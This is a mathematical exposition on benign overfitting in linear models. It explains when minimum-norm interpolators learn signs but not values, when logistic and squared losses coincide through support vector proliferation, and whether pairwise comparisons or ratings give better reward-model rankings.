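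$$\lambda_{\text{strong}} = \frac{n^{-q}d}{n^r} = n^{p-q-r}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{weak}} = \frac{(1-n^{-q})\,d}{d-n^r}\approx 1 .$$

Raising $q$ weakens the strong features, until at $q = p-r$ all variances are equal. As $n$ grows with the exponents fixed, the errors converge to these limits:

| Range of $q$ | Value error, fit to real labels | Sign error, fit to binary labels |
|---|---|---|
| $q < 1-r$ | 0 | 0 |
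| $1-r < q < 1-r+\tfrac{p-1}{2}$ | 1 | 0 |
| $1-r+\tfrac{p-1}{2} < q \le p-r$ | 1 | 1/2 |

A value error of 1 is again no better than predicting zero, and a sign error of one half is no better than guessing at random. The middle row is the intermediate regime.

Both boundaries follow from the alias calculation. Each group of aliases has $K = n^{p-1}$ members, because $n^p$ features share only $n$ distinguishable patterns. The strong variance $n^{p-q-r}$ exceeds $K$ exactly when $q < 1-r$, which is the boundary for values. It exceeds $\sqrt K = n^{(p-1)/2}$ exactly when $q < 1-r+\tfrac{p-1}{2}$, which is the boundary for signs. The regime where only signs can be learned therefore has width $(p-1)/2$, and it is wider when the number of features grows faster with the number of examples. When all features have equal variance, neither signs nor values can be learned.

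Label noise doesn't contribute to the failure to learn values, because the weak features are numerous enough to absorb the noise for every permitted choice of exponents. Muthukumar and colleagues chose such a spectrum to isolate the loss of signal. Independent noise in the real labels wouldn't change how survival scales with $n$ either.

Flipped binary labels don't change the limits either, although they shrink the weights. The fit recovers the true feature from its average product with the label. For a real-valued label this product is $z^2$, which averages 1. For an error-free binary label it is $|z|$, which averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$ for a standard Gaussian. Flips reverse the product's sign a fraction $\nu^*$ of the time, which multiplies the average by $1-2\nu^*$. If 10% of the binary labels are flipped, survival is about 64% of what real-valued labels would give. That factor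 stays fixed as $n$ grows, while the ratio of survival to contamination grows without limit in the first two regimes, so the sign error still vanishes there.

The table's columns report fits to different labels, but this difference doesn't cause the gap. Muthukumar and colleagues observe that interpolating the real-valued labels gives essentially the same sign error in the limit.

### The regimes with 529 examples

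With $p = 3/2$ and $r = 1/2$, the boundaries fall at $q = 0.5$ and $q = 0.75$, and $q$ can't exceed 1. For $n = 529$ there are 12,167 features, of which 23 are strong. The next table shows one value of $q$ from each regime. The variances follow exactly from the definition. Survival, value error and sign error are approximate averages from standard large-sample formulas. Survival and value error are for a fit to real-valued labels, and sign error is for a fit to binary labels without flips.

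| $q$ | Strong variance | Weak variance | Survival | Value error | Sign error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 43.1 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 12.3 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 40% |

At this size the regimes blend together. At $q = 0.6$, the value error tends to 1 and the sign error to 0 in the limit, but here the fit still predicts values fairly well and makes many sign errors. Convergence is very slow because the ratio of survival to contamination grows only about as $n^{0.15}$, so doubling it takes roughly a hundred times as many examples. Survival falls about as $n^{-0.1}$ and doesn't drop below 0.1 until $n$ reaches several billion.

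Muthukumar and colleagues simulated the same setting, first with 529 examples and 12,167 features. They varied $q$ and measured the value error of a model fit to real-valued labels and the sign errors of two models fit to binary labels, the minimum-norm interpolator and the maximum-margin classifier. The two sign-error curves were very similar, which is consistent with another of their theorems, which describes when the two solutions coincide. As they then increased the number of examples, keeping $d = n^{3/2}$, the errors converged to the limits in the theorem.

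The gap is much larger with more features. With the same 529 examples and 23 strong features but $p = 3$ and $q = 1$, there are about 148 million features, and the example sits in the middle of a wider intermediate regime. The approximations give a survival of 0.04, a value error of 0.92 and a sign error of about 8%. Most of the sign error comes from the other 22 strong features, whose weights the fit has to estimate from a few hundred binary labels. The weak features take nearly all of the true weight but hardly affect the signs.

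### Other spectra and other features

The two error formulas hold for any spectrum, and Muthukumar and colleagues also bound survival and contamination for spectra with more than two levels. They argue that the intermediate regime persists when the features are independent with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Their proofs don't cover kernel methods, which are linear models in a very large set of features. Those features are all computed from the same input, so they can depend on one another in complicated ways. *Harmless interpolation in regression and classification with structured features* (2021) later addressed that case with sufficient conditions that involve only the kernel's eigenvalues, which correspond to the feature spectrum. In 2022, Subramanian and colleagues introduced a version of the two-level model with many classes and conjectured where its regimes begin and end. Wu and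 Sahai proved that conjecture in *Precise Asymptotic Generalization for Multiclass Classification with Overparameterized Linear Models*.

Adding features can also create the gap. Liu and Xia (2026), in *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion*, compare a learner that sees one of two statistically dependent blocks of Gaussian features with one that sees both. The real and binary labels come from the same underlying score, so only the available features change. In one construction, a learner with either block alone fails on both values and signs, while a learner with both blocks predicts signs accurately but not values. In another, either block alone is enough for both tasks, and combining them makes the values inaccurate but not the signs. The added features can raise or lower survival and contamination separately, and the sign error depends only on their ratio.

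### A failure of scale

If the trouble in the intermediate regime is that survival is too small, multiplying every prediction by the same large number should help. Multiplying by $1/\mathrm{SU}$ gives

$$\frac{f}{\mathrm{SU}} = z + \frac{\mathrm{CN}}{\mathrm{SU}}\,v ,$$

and the value error becomes

$$\left(\frac{\mathrm{CN}}{\mathrm{SU}}\right)^2 .$$

The same ratio determines the sign error, so whenever the sign error goes to zero, the value error of the rescaled predictor does too. In the two-level model with one true feature, regression therefore fails because the fitted function, though it has the right shape, is too small by a constant factor.

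For the predictor with survival 0.1 and contamination 0.01, multiplying by 10 cuts the value error from 0.81 to 0.01. For the one with survival 0.9 and contamination 0.3, dividing by 0.9 raises the error slightly, from 0.10 to 0.11, because the contamination grows too. The multiplier that minimises the value error is $\mathrm{SU}/(\mathrm{SU}^2+\mathrm{CN}^2)$, which happens to equal 1 for this predictor, and the smallest error it can achieve is

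$$\frac{\mathrm{CN}^2}{\mathrm{SU}^2+\mathrm{CN}^2} = \sin^2(\pi\times\text{sign error}).$$

Once each predictor has its best multiplier, the one with better signs always has better values. The reversal in the first table disappears.

The multiplier is hard to find from the training set alone, because an exact fit reproduces every training label and its predictions there show no shrinkage. A developer who has some real labels for examples outside the training set can regress those labels on the model's predictions and use the slope as the multiplier. A small sample may be enough, since this estimates a single number. Without such labels, the developer would have to calculate the survival from the spectrum.

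Binary labels also cannot reveal the scale of the true values if they depend only on the sign of $z$. The labels are the same whether the true values typically lie between −1 and 1 or between −100 and 100, so more data does not help. *Task Shift* (LaBonte, Lai and Muthukumar, 2025) studies how well a minimum-norm fit to error-free binary labels predicts real values. If the true values have variance $S^2$, the survival of each true feature contains the factor $\sqrt{2/(\pi S^2)}$. Even if the spectrum causes no other loss, the predicted values are right only when $S^2 = 2/\pi$. A developer who knows $S^2$ can remove this part of the error by multiplying the predictions by $\sqrt{\pi S^2/2}$.

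### Why one multiplier may not be enough

A single multiplier works because there is a single survival to correct. Suppose instead that the true value is a sum over several features, $z = \sum_j a_j u_j$, where $u_j$ is feature $j$ scaled to variance 1 and $a_j$ is its contribution. LaBonte and colleagues show that the value error is then

$$\sum_j a_j^2\,(\mathrm{SU}_j-1)^2 + \mathrm{CN}^2 ,$$

with a separate survival for every true feature. Apart from the factor that binary labels introduce, each survival is approximately

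$$\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ depends on the spectrum and the number of examples and is the same for all features. True features of equal variance shrink equally, and one multiplier restores them all. True features of unequal variance shrink by different amounts, which changes their relative importance in the prediction.

The number of training examples, $n$, limits how much the fit can keep across all features. With real-valued labels, if feature $j$ were the true one, the fit would keep a fraction $\varphi_j^\top(\Phi\Phi^\top)^{-1}\varphi_j$ of it, where $\varphi_j$ lists the feature's values on the training set. Because $\Phi\Phi^\top = \sum_j\varphi_j\varphi_j^\top$, these fractions add up to the trace of the $n\times n$ identity matrix, which is $n$. With 529 examples and 12,167 features, the average fraction is 1/23. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) proves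 a conservation law of this kind for kernel regression and shows that raising the variance along one direction can only help the fit learn that direction and can only hurt the others, so a developer can't protect every possible true feature at once by rescaling the features.

If two true features contribute equally to $z$ but have survivals of 0.2 and 0.02, no single multiplier can correct both, even without contamination. For $\kappa = 98$, these are the survivals of features with variances 24.5 and 2. Multiplying the predictions by 5 corrects the first feature but leaves the second at a tenth of its proper weight, while multiplying by 50 corrects the second but gives the first ten times its proper weight. The best multiplier, about 5.4, still leaves a value error of 0.40 when $z$ has variance 1.

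Unequal shrinkage also causes sign errors. If the true and predicted values are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and correlation $\rho$, the predicted sign is wrong with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$, and rescaling the predictions by the best single multiplier leaves a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the true variance unexplained. In the example $\rho$ is 0.77, so 22% of the signs are wrong. The signs are all correct only when $\rho = 1$, and a single multiplier then corrects the values too. In the Gaussian case, unequal shrinkage therefore can't leave every sign right while making the values impossible to correct with a single multiplier.

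This link depends on the Gaussian assumption. Suppose the true value is $2u_1+u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent and each equals 1 or −1 with equal probability. The sum always has the same sign as $u_1$. A predictor that outputs $u_1$ therefore gets every sign right, but rescaling it cannot bring its value error below a fifth of the variance of the true values.

In the two-level spectrum, the problem arises when some of the true value comes from weak features. In the intermediate regime, the survival of a weak feature falls as $n^{1-p}$, faster than that of a strong one, which falls as $n^{(1-r)-q}$. Suppose a fifth of the variance of $z$ comes from one weak feature. As the number of examples grows, that part vanishes relative to the rest, so the best rescaled value error approaches 0.2 and the sign error approaches 15%, rather than zero. LaBonte and colleagues find that the fit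 loses the weak features' contribution even in the first regime, where strong features survive in full.

Because the shrinkage follows a known pattern, a developer may be able to correct it one feature at a time. LaBonte and colleagues propose first using the fit to binary labels to identify the true features, for instance by taking the $t$ largest weights if there are $t$ true features. They then collect $m$ real labels and run ordinary least squares on those features alone, which gives a value error of order $t\sigma^2/m$ for label noise of variance $\sigma^2$. In simulations with two true features, contributing 1 and −0.5, the method predicted values well even for a spectrum on which the minimum-norm fit to real labels failed. The guarantee requires uncorrelated features and far fewer than $\sqrt n$ true ones, and the developer must know either the number of true features or the variance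 of every feature. LaBonte and colleagues leave open whether a small sample of real labels can correct the values when the true weights are not sparse.

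## When logistic and squared losses give the same predictor

The sign results of Muthukumar and colleagues concern the minimum-norm interpolator of binary labels, which comes from training with the squared loss on +1s and −1s. Developers who collect comparisons normally train with the Bradley-Terry loss, which generally gives different weights. With enough features, however, the two losses give weights that point in exactly the same direction, so the sign results also apply to Bradley-Terry training.

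### Reward gaps without limit

For training pair $i$, let $\psi_i$ be the preferred response's feature list minus the rejected one's, so that a linear model's reward gap is $w\cdot\psi_i$. The gradient of the total Bradley-Terry loss $L$ is then

$$\nabla L(w) = -\sum_i \frac{\psi_i}{1+e^{w\cdot\psi_i}} .$$

The pairs are consistent, or linearly separable, if some weight vector $w^*$ puts them all in the labelled order, so that $w^*\cdot\psi_i>0$ for every $i$. The dot product of $w^*$ with the gradient is then a sum of negative terms for every $w$, so the gradient is never zero and the loss has no minimum at finite weights. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that gradient descent with a small enough step size drives the loss towards zero while every reward gap grows without limit.

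This problem also arises in the original Bradley-Terry model, where each item has its own strength. An item that has won at least once and never lost gets an infinite estimated strength. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) gives the condition for finite estimates, which Ford published in 1957: for every division of the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. Comparisons that all agree with one ranking violate this condition, because nothing has beaten the top item. Repeated noisy comparisons usually satisfy it. In simulations with ten items, *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) found that the condition held 98.8% of the time when each pair was compared four times.

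Label noise does not protect an overparameterised reward model in this way, because the model can usually fit the mislabelled pairs too, unless the preferences form a cycle.

### The direction settles

Although the weights grow forever, their proportions converge. Soudry and colleagues show that after $t$ steps

$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the maximum-margin classifier, the shortest weight vector that gives every training pair a gap of at least 1. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all data sets and grows more slowly than $\log t$ for the rest. The starting point and the step size affect only the remainder, so they don't change the final direction.

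Suppose two pairs have feature differences (1, 1) and (3, 0). The maximum-margin weights are (0.5, 0.5), which give gaps of 1 and 1.5, so under gradient descent the gaps grow roughly as $\log t$ and $1.5\log t$. If we ignore the bounded remainder, the gaps are about 6.9 and 10.4 after a thousand steps. After a million steps, both have doubled to about 13.8 and 20.7, and their ratio is still 1.5.

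The margin matters because the logistic loss has an exponential tail. A pair with a large gap $g$ contributes to the gradient with a coefficient of about $e^{-g}$. If one pair's gap is smaller than another's by $\tfrac{1}{2}\log t$ after $t$ steps, its coefficient is about 32 times as large after a thousand steps and 1,000 times as large after a million. Eventually only the pairs with the smallest gap affect the direction, so the weights approach a sum of those pairs' feature lists with non-negative coefficients. The maximum-margin classifier has exactly this form. Soudry and colleagues report from follow-up work that losses whose tails fall only polynomially do not lead to this classifier.

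The error in the direction shrinks only as $1/\log t$, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. The training loss falls much faster, as $1/t$, and can look negligible long before the direction has converged.

The loss on held-out pairs can rise while the ranking improves. If the maximum-margin classifier puts a held-out pair in the wrong order, that pair's gap becomes ever more negative, and its loss grows as $\log t$. Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a neural network trained to classify images. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, but its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They advise against using validation loss to decide when to stop training. For a reward model, this would mean monitoring ranking error on held-out pairs instead.

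These results are about linear models, but Soudry and colleagues note that they also apply to the last layer of a network once the layers below it stop changing. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem in this way to a reward model with a linear layer on top of fixed features.

### When every pair is a support vector

A training pair is a support vector if the maximum-margin classifier gives it a gap of exactly 1. In the example, the first pair is a support vector and the second, with its gap of 1.5, is not. The minimum-norm interpolator of the binary labels must give both pairs a gap of exactly 1, so its weights are (1/3, 2/3). These point in a different direction from the maximum-margin weights (0.5, 0.5), so the two predictors rank some new pairs differently.

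If every training pair is a support vector, the two losses give the same predictor up to scale. The maximum-margin classifier is the shortest vector that gives every pair a gap of at least 1. In this case every gap is exactly 1, so the classifier interpolates the labels. Every other interpolator also has gaps of at least 1, so none can be shorter. The maximum-margin classifier is therefore the minimum-norm interpolator. Gradient descent on the squared loss, started from zero, converges to this vector, and gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss converges to its direction.

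Extra features can make the two losses give the same predictor. Suppose each pair in the example has its own feature with value 2, so that the differences become (1, 1, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 0, 2). The minimum-norm interpolator of the binary labels then has weights (19, 10, 20, 6)/69, which are also the maximum-margin weights.

To check for the equivalence, one can use the dual form of the maximum-margin problem, which has one number $a_i\ge 0$ for each training pair. The solution is $\hat w=\sum_i a_i\psi_i$, and $a_i$ can be positive only if pair $i$ has a gap of exactly 1. The minimum-norm interpolator is also a weighted sum of the $\psi_i$, with coefficients

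$$a = K^{-1}\mathbf 1,\qquad K_{ij}=\psi_i\cdot\psi_j ,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a list of $n$ ones, for $n$ pairs. Nothing in this formula keeps the coefficients from being negative. If they all turn out positive, the interpolator satisfies every condition for the maximum-margin solution, and the two coincide. Muthukumar and colleagues rely on this argument. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, prove the converse as well, provided that $K$ and the matrices left after removing any one pair are invertible. In the example, the coefficients are 2/3 and −1/9 without the private features, and 10/69 and 3/69 with them.

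Hsu and colleagues also give an equivalent test that is easier to interpret. The coefficient $a_i$ is positive exactly when the minimum-norm interpolator fitted to all the other pairs predicts a gap below 1 for pair $i$. In the two-feature example, the interpolator fitted to the first pair predicts a gap of 1.5 for the second, so the second isn't needed to reach the margin. With private features, the prediction falls to 0.5. Every pair is therefore a support vector when each pair's gap, as predicted from the others, is below 1.

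### How many features this takes

Theorem 11 of Muthukumar and colleagues gives a sufficient number of features. For $n$ examples with $d$ independent Gaussian features of equal variance, and labels fixed independently of the features, every example is a support vector with probability at least $1-2/n$ if

$$d > 10\,n\ln n + n - 1 .$$

For $n=100$, the right-hand side is $1{,}000\times 4.605+99\approx 4{,}704$, so about 4,700 features guarantee the equivalence with probability at least 98%.

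The true threshold is much lower. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, prove that for large $n$ the change happens at

$$d = 2\,n\ln n ,$$

which is about 920 features for 100 examples. The removal test shows where this comes from. With features of variance 1, the interpolator fitted to the other examples has a squared length of about $n/d$, so its prediction for the removed example is roughly Gaussian with variance $n/d$. The largest of $n$ such predictions is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}\cdot\sqrt{n/d}$, and this is below 1 when $d$ exceeds $2n\ln n$. The change isn't abrupt at moderate sizes. Ardeshir and colleagues bound the width of the transition by a constant times $n\sqrt{\log n}$.

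They also ran 400 trials for each of many combinations of $n$ and $d$, with features from six distributions, some of them discrete, biased or heavier-tailed than a Gaussian. The transition appeared in the same place for all six. For independent features with light tails, they prove that the required number of features grows at least as fast as $n\log n$, so ten or a hundred times as many features as examples stops being enough as $n$ grows.

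For features of unequal variance, Hsu and colleagues give a condition on the effective ranks $r_0$ and $R_0$ of the whole spectrum, which also appear in Bartlett and colleagues' work on benign overfitting. Every example is a support vector with high probability if $R_0$ is much larger than $n$ and $r_0$ is much larger than $n\log n$. Theorem 11 had required $R_0$ to be much larger than $n^2\log n$ and $r_0$ much larger than $n^{3/2}\log n$, partly because its result for unequal variances holds for all $2^n$ possible labellings at once. Hsu and colleagues consider one labelling, which may depend on the features. Their model includes labels drawn with a logistic probability, as Bradley-Terry assumes.

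The sharper conditions matter for the two-level spectrum with $d=n^p$ features, $n^r$ of them strong, where a larger $q$ makes the strong features weaker. Theorem 11 covers this spectrum only if $p>2$ and $q>\tfrac32-r$, whereas the conditions of Hsu and colleagues hold for every $p>1$ when $q>1-r$. Value prediction starts to fail at the same threshold, $q=1-r$, so the equivalence holds throughout the intermediate regime for large $n$. In that regime, Bradley-Terry training to convergence gives the same vanishing sign error as the squared loss on the same labels.

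Muthukumar and colleagues had already seen in a simulation with 529 examples that the theorem's conditions were stricter than necessary. With $p=\tfrac32$ and $r=\tfrac12$, the fraction of examples that were support vectors rose with $q$ and reached 1 near $q=0.7$. Theorem 11 gives no guarantee for this $p$ at any $q$, and its second condition alone would require $q>1$. At $q=0.7$, $R_0$ is about 11,500, $r_0$ is about 1,850 and $n\ln n$ is about 3,300, so even the sharper conditions, taken literally at this size, would not predict the result.

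The equivalence can also hold when features aren't independent. Hsu and colleagues fit 32 examples with 32,769 sine and cosine features under two spectra. For the spectrum with $R_0\approx108$ and $r_0\approx22$, the maximum-margin classifier and the interpolator are identical. For the one with $R_0\approx3.2$ and $r_0\approx2.2$, only 18 of the 32 examples are support vectors, and the two functions visibly differ.

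In older theory, a large number of support vectors is a bad sign because some bounds on classification error are proportional to the fraction of examples that are support vectors. Such a bound is useless when every example is a support vector, even though the classification error can still go to zero.

### Shared responses and other optimisers

Preference data can rule out the equivalence no matter how many features there are. Suppose raters compare three responses to one prompt in all three pairs and rank them A, B, C. The reward gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. If those are both at least 1, the gap between A and C is at least 2, so the pair (A, C) can't be a support vector. A squared loss with a target gap of 1 on every pair also can't reach zero on these data. The theorems fit better when each response appears in only one pair. The relevant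 spectrum is then that of the feature differences, where features that describe only the prompt cancel out.

The optimiser also matters. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's gradient size plus a small constant $\epsilon$. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) shows that with $\epsilon$ set to zero, logistic training on separable data approaches the maximum margin in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that with a small positive $\epsilon$, such as PyTorch's default of $10^{-8}$, the classifier first comes close to the best $\ell_\infty$ margin and moves towards the Euclidean one only much later. The number of steps needed to reach a fixed level of Euclidean accuracy is polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ if the step size falls as $1/\sqrt t$, and exponential in $1/\epsilon$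 if it falls as $1/t$.

Both analyses use the whole training set at every step. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data on which Adam with one example per step converges to the Euclidean maximum margin instead, so the batch size can also change which predictor Adam converges to. A developer who trains with Adam therefore can't assume that the Euclidean thresholds apply. Ardeshir and colleagues conjecture, partly from simulations, that the equivalence needs far more features for the $\ell_1$ norm than for the Euclidean norm.

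### The labels still matter

For a fixed set of binary labels, the choice between logistic and squared loss can therefore make no difference. There is some evidence of this beyond linear models. Muthukumar and colleagues cite a comparison by Hui and Belkin across modern neural networks, in which the two kinds of loss gave similar results and squared loss did better on most classification tasks.

Replacing binary labels with ratings can change the ranking even when changing the loss can't. Suppose raters scored the responses in the two earlier pairs with private features, and the rating gaps were 1 and 3. The minimum-norm fit to those gaps has weights (49, 4, 8, 30)/69, compared with (19, 10, 20, 6)/69 for the binary labels. For a new pair whose features differ by (−1, 3, 0, 0), the binary fit predicts a gap of 0.16 and the ratings fit predicts −0.54, so they rank the two responses in opposite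 orders. Both fits minimise a squared loss on the same responses, so the disagreement comes entirely from the labels. Which fit is correct depends on the true reward.

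## Does the result favour pairwise labels?

A model that fits its training data exactly can learn signs on some spectra where it cannot learn values. A pairwise label is the sign of a reward difference, so developers might do better to collect comparisons instead of ratings. Checking this requires restating the theorem for pairs of responses.

### From signs to rankings

Two responses to the same prompt, placed in random order, have the feature difference $\psi=\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$. If the true reward is a weighted sum of features with weights $w^*$, the reward gap is $w^*\cdot\psi$. This gap takes the place of the true value $z$ in the theorem, and the pairwise label is its sign, +1 if the first response is better and −1 if the second is. A model with weights $\hat w$ predicts a gap of $\hat w\cdot\psi$. It gets the sign wrong exactly when it ranks the two responses in the wrong order,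 so sign error on feature differences is ranking error within prompts.

The order of the responses in each pair has to be random because the theorem assumes features with mean zero. If the better response always came first, any feature positively correlated with quality would have a positive mean difference. Swapping the responses negates $\psi$ and flips the label, so it doesn't change the fitted weights.

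Features that describe only the prompt cancel out when we take the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the minimum-norm fit gives them no weight. Only the variation between responses remains. If feature $j$ has variance $\lambda_j$ within prompts, its difference has variance $2\lambda_j$. Doubling every variance doesn't change survival or contamination, so the regime depends on the within-prompt spectrum. This can differ greatly from the spectrum of the raw features if prompts vary more than the responses to any one of them.

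The same pairs can also be labelled with a real number, the gap between the two responses' rewards or ratings. Lee and colleagues analyse pairwise regression, which fits these gaps with the squared loss. The theorem therefore lets us compare the two kinds of label on identical inputs.

### The tempting argument

The case for comparisons would run as follows:

1. Reward models fit their training labels exactly.
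2. Their features lie in the intermediate regime, where exact fits can learn signs but not values.
3. What developers need from a reward model is a correct ranking.
4. Models trained on ratings fail in the intermediate regime.
5. Developers should therefore collect pairwise labels.

Whether reward models fit their labels exactly is an empirical question that depends on how long developers train them. Ranking is what matters for best-of-N sampling, but this is less clearly true for reinforcement learning.

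The claim about the intermediate regime is hard to check because the regimes describe what happens to the errors as the number of examples grows while three exponents stay fixed, and a developer has one data set of one size. The developer can work out exponents that match that data set, but they may predict little. In the earlier example with 529 training examples and 12,167 features, $q=0.6$ lies inside the intermediate regime, but both errors were still far from their limits.

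Some reward models fall outside all three regimes. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained a linear reward layer on fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 preference pairs at a time. Llama produces 4,096 features, fewer than half the number of examples, but the theorem applies only when there are more features than examples. Developers who train the whole network adjust billions of parameters, but the features then change during training, so the theorem doesn't cover that case either.

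Even if the first three premises hold, the argument fails because the fourth confuses the label with the test. The failure in the intermediate regime is in value error. The theorem gives value error for a fit to real-valued labels and sign error for a fit to binary labels, so a fair comparison of the labels would need to apply the same test to both fits.

Muthukumar and colleagues supply what is needed for that in an appendix, where they bound survival (Theorem 22) and contamination (Theorem 23) for both kinds of label. Applied to the two-level spectrum with $q>1-r$, their bounds for real-valued labels are, with probability approaching 1,

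$$\mathrm{SU}\ \ge\ L\,n^{(1-r)-q},\qquad \mathrm{CN}\ \le\ U\,n^{-m/2}\sqrt{\ln n},\qquad m=\min\{p-1,\;2q+r-1\},$$

where $L$ and $U$ are positive constants. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{SU}}{\mathrm{CN}}\ \ge\ \frac{L}{U}\cdot\frac{n^{(1-r)-q+m/2}}{\sqrt{\ln n}} .$$

If $m=p-1$, the exponent of $n$ is positive exactly when $q<1-r+\tfrac{p-1}{2}$, the upper boundary of the intermediate regime. If $m=2q+r-1$, the exponent is $(1-r)/2$, which is always positive. The ratio therefore grows without limit throughout the intermediate regime. Since the ranking error depends only on this ratio, a model fitted to exact reward gaps also ends up ranking perfectly.

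With the remaining bounds, one can fill in both tests for both labels. These are the limits as $n$ grows, for true gaps with variance 1 and comparisons without flips:

| Range of $q$ | Value error, real labels | Ranking error, real labels | Value error, binary labels | Ranking error, binary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q<1-r$ | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| $1-r<q<1-r+\tfrac{p-1}{2}$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
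| $q>1-r+\tfrac{p-1}{2}$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

In the limit, the two labels give the same ranking error in every row. They differ only in the first row, where real-valued labels do better. The 0.04 depends on the scale of the true gaps, which can't be recovered from binary labels of this kind. Even if we knew for certain that a reward model was in the intermediate regime, that would be no reason to prefer comparisons, because its values would be unusable without rescaling under either label.

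The earlier case with 529 training examples and 148 million features shows the same thing at a finite size. When the model is fit to exact reward gaps, the large-sample formulas give a value error of 0.92, barely better than predicting zero, but a ranking error of about 6%. When it is fit to error-free comparisons of the same pairs, the ranking error is about 8%.

### What a binary label costs

The difference between 6% and 8% comes from information that the sign leaves out. Let $y$ be the binary label and $c$ its average product with the true gap $z$. If a fixed share $\nu$ of the labels is flipped, then

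$$c=\mathbb E[yz]=(1-2\nu)\,\mathbb E|z|=(1-2\nu)\sqrt{2/\pi}\ \approx\ 0.80\,(1-2\nu).$$

Now write the label as

$$y=c\,z+e ,$$

where the remainder $e$ is uncorrelated with $z$ and has variance $1-c^2$. The closed form for the minimum-norm interpolator is linear in the labels. The fit to the binary labels is therefore $c$ times the fit to the true gaps, plus a fit to $e$.

The first part does no harm to the ranking, because it shrinks survival and contamination together. The harm comes from $e$, which acts as label noise. After division by $c$, a binary label is equivalent to a reward gap with added noise of variance

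$$\frac{1-c^2}{c^2}=\frac{1}{c^2}-1 .$$

When the true gap has variance 1, even an error-free comparison is as noisy as a rating gap with error variance 0.57. If 10% of comparisons are flipped, the equivalent error variance rises to 1.45.

None of this changes the limiting ranking errors in the table, because the ratio of survival to contamination still grows without bound in the first two regimes as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped. But developers have limited data, and the ratio can grow as slowly as $n^{0.15}$, so making up for a constant-factor reduction in it can take far more examples.

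The next table gives approximate ranking errors for the earlier spectrum with 529 pairs and 12,167 features, using the same large-sample formulas. "Noisy gaps" are reward gaps plus independent noise with the same variance as the true gaps.

| $q$ | Exact gaps | Comparisons, no flips | Noisy gaps | Comparisons, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4% | 10% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 12% | 18% | 20% | 22% |
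| 0.9 | 38% | 40% | 42% | 42% |

The choice of label matters most at $q=0.4$, where the spectrum is good. A fit to exact gaps then recovers most of the true weight and leaves little to contaminate the other features, but a fit to comparisons still has to absorb $e$. Muthukumar and colleagues' bounds have the same pattern. When $q<1-r$, their upper bound on contamination for exact real-valued labels has an extra factor of $n^{q-(1-r)}$, which shrinks as $n$ grows and is absent from the bound for binary labels. At $q=0.9$, so little can be learned from 529 pairs that the choice of label hardly matters.

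Because $y$ and $z$ both have variance 1, $c$ is also the correlation between the label and the true reward gap. For the model with one true feature, this suggests that of two kinds of label on the same pairs, the one more correlated with the true gap gives the lower ranking error. When survival is small, the correlation also determines how many pairs a label needs to match exact gaps. With the features held fixed, survival grows in proportion to $n$ and contamination to $\sqrt n$, so their ratio grows as $\sqrt n$. A label with correlation $\rho$ multiplies this ratio by $\rho$, so it needs $1/\rho^2$ times as many pairs. Error-free comparisons need 1.57 times as many, and comparisons with 10% flips need 2.45 times as many.

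Raters' noise enters through the same correlation. Suppose a rater who scores two responses separately makes an error of variance $\sigma^2$ in the gap, and a rater who compares them directly judges the gap with an error of variance $\tau^2$ and reports only its sign. If both errors are Gaussian and the true gap has variance 1, the correlations are $1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$ and $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sqrt{1+\tau^2}$. Comparisons give the better ranking only if

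$$1+\sigma^2\ >\ \frac{\pi}{2}\,(1+\tau^2).$$

This never holds when the two errors are equally large, because the comparison is then just a rating gap with its size removed. For it to hold when $\sigma^2=1$, the error of direct comparison must have a variance below about 0.27, so raters would have to be a good deal more consistent when they compare than when they rate. They may well be. Pukdee and colleagues write that people often find it far easier to state a preference than to give a calibrated score. That is a much better argument for pairwise labels than anything in the theorem, but it is about people and would be just as strong for a reward model with fewer features than examples.

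The answer also depends on price, because a rating gap takes two ratings and a comparison takes one judgement. If every judgement costs one unit, an exact gap costs 2 units, while reaching the same accuracy with error-free comparisons costs 1.57, which favours comparisons. But a developer with ratings can fit each one separately instead of fitting gaps, which makes every response its own training example. If the prompts contributed nothing to either the features or the ratings, $n$ exact ratings would be worth as much as $n$ exact gaps, and the same accuracy would cost only 1 unit. The actual saving depends on how much of a rating reflects the prompt.

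### Flips that depend on the reward gap

In the theorem, a comparison between an excellent and a terrible response is as likely to be flipped as one between two near-equals. In the Bradley-Terry model, flips are common when the gap is small and rare when it is large. If the flip probability is $\nu(z)$, the average product becomes

$$c=\mathbb E\big[\,|z|\,(1-2\nu(z))\,\big].$$

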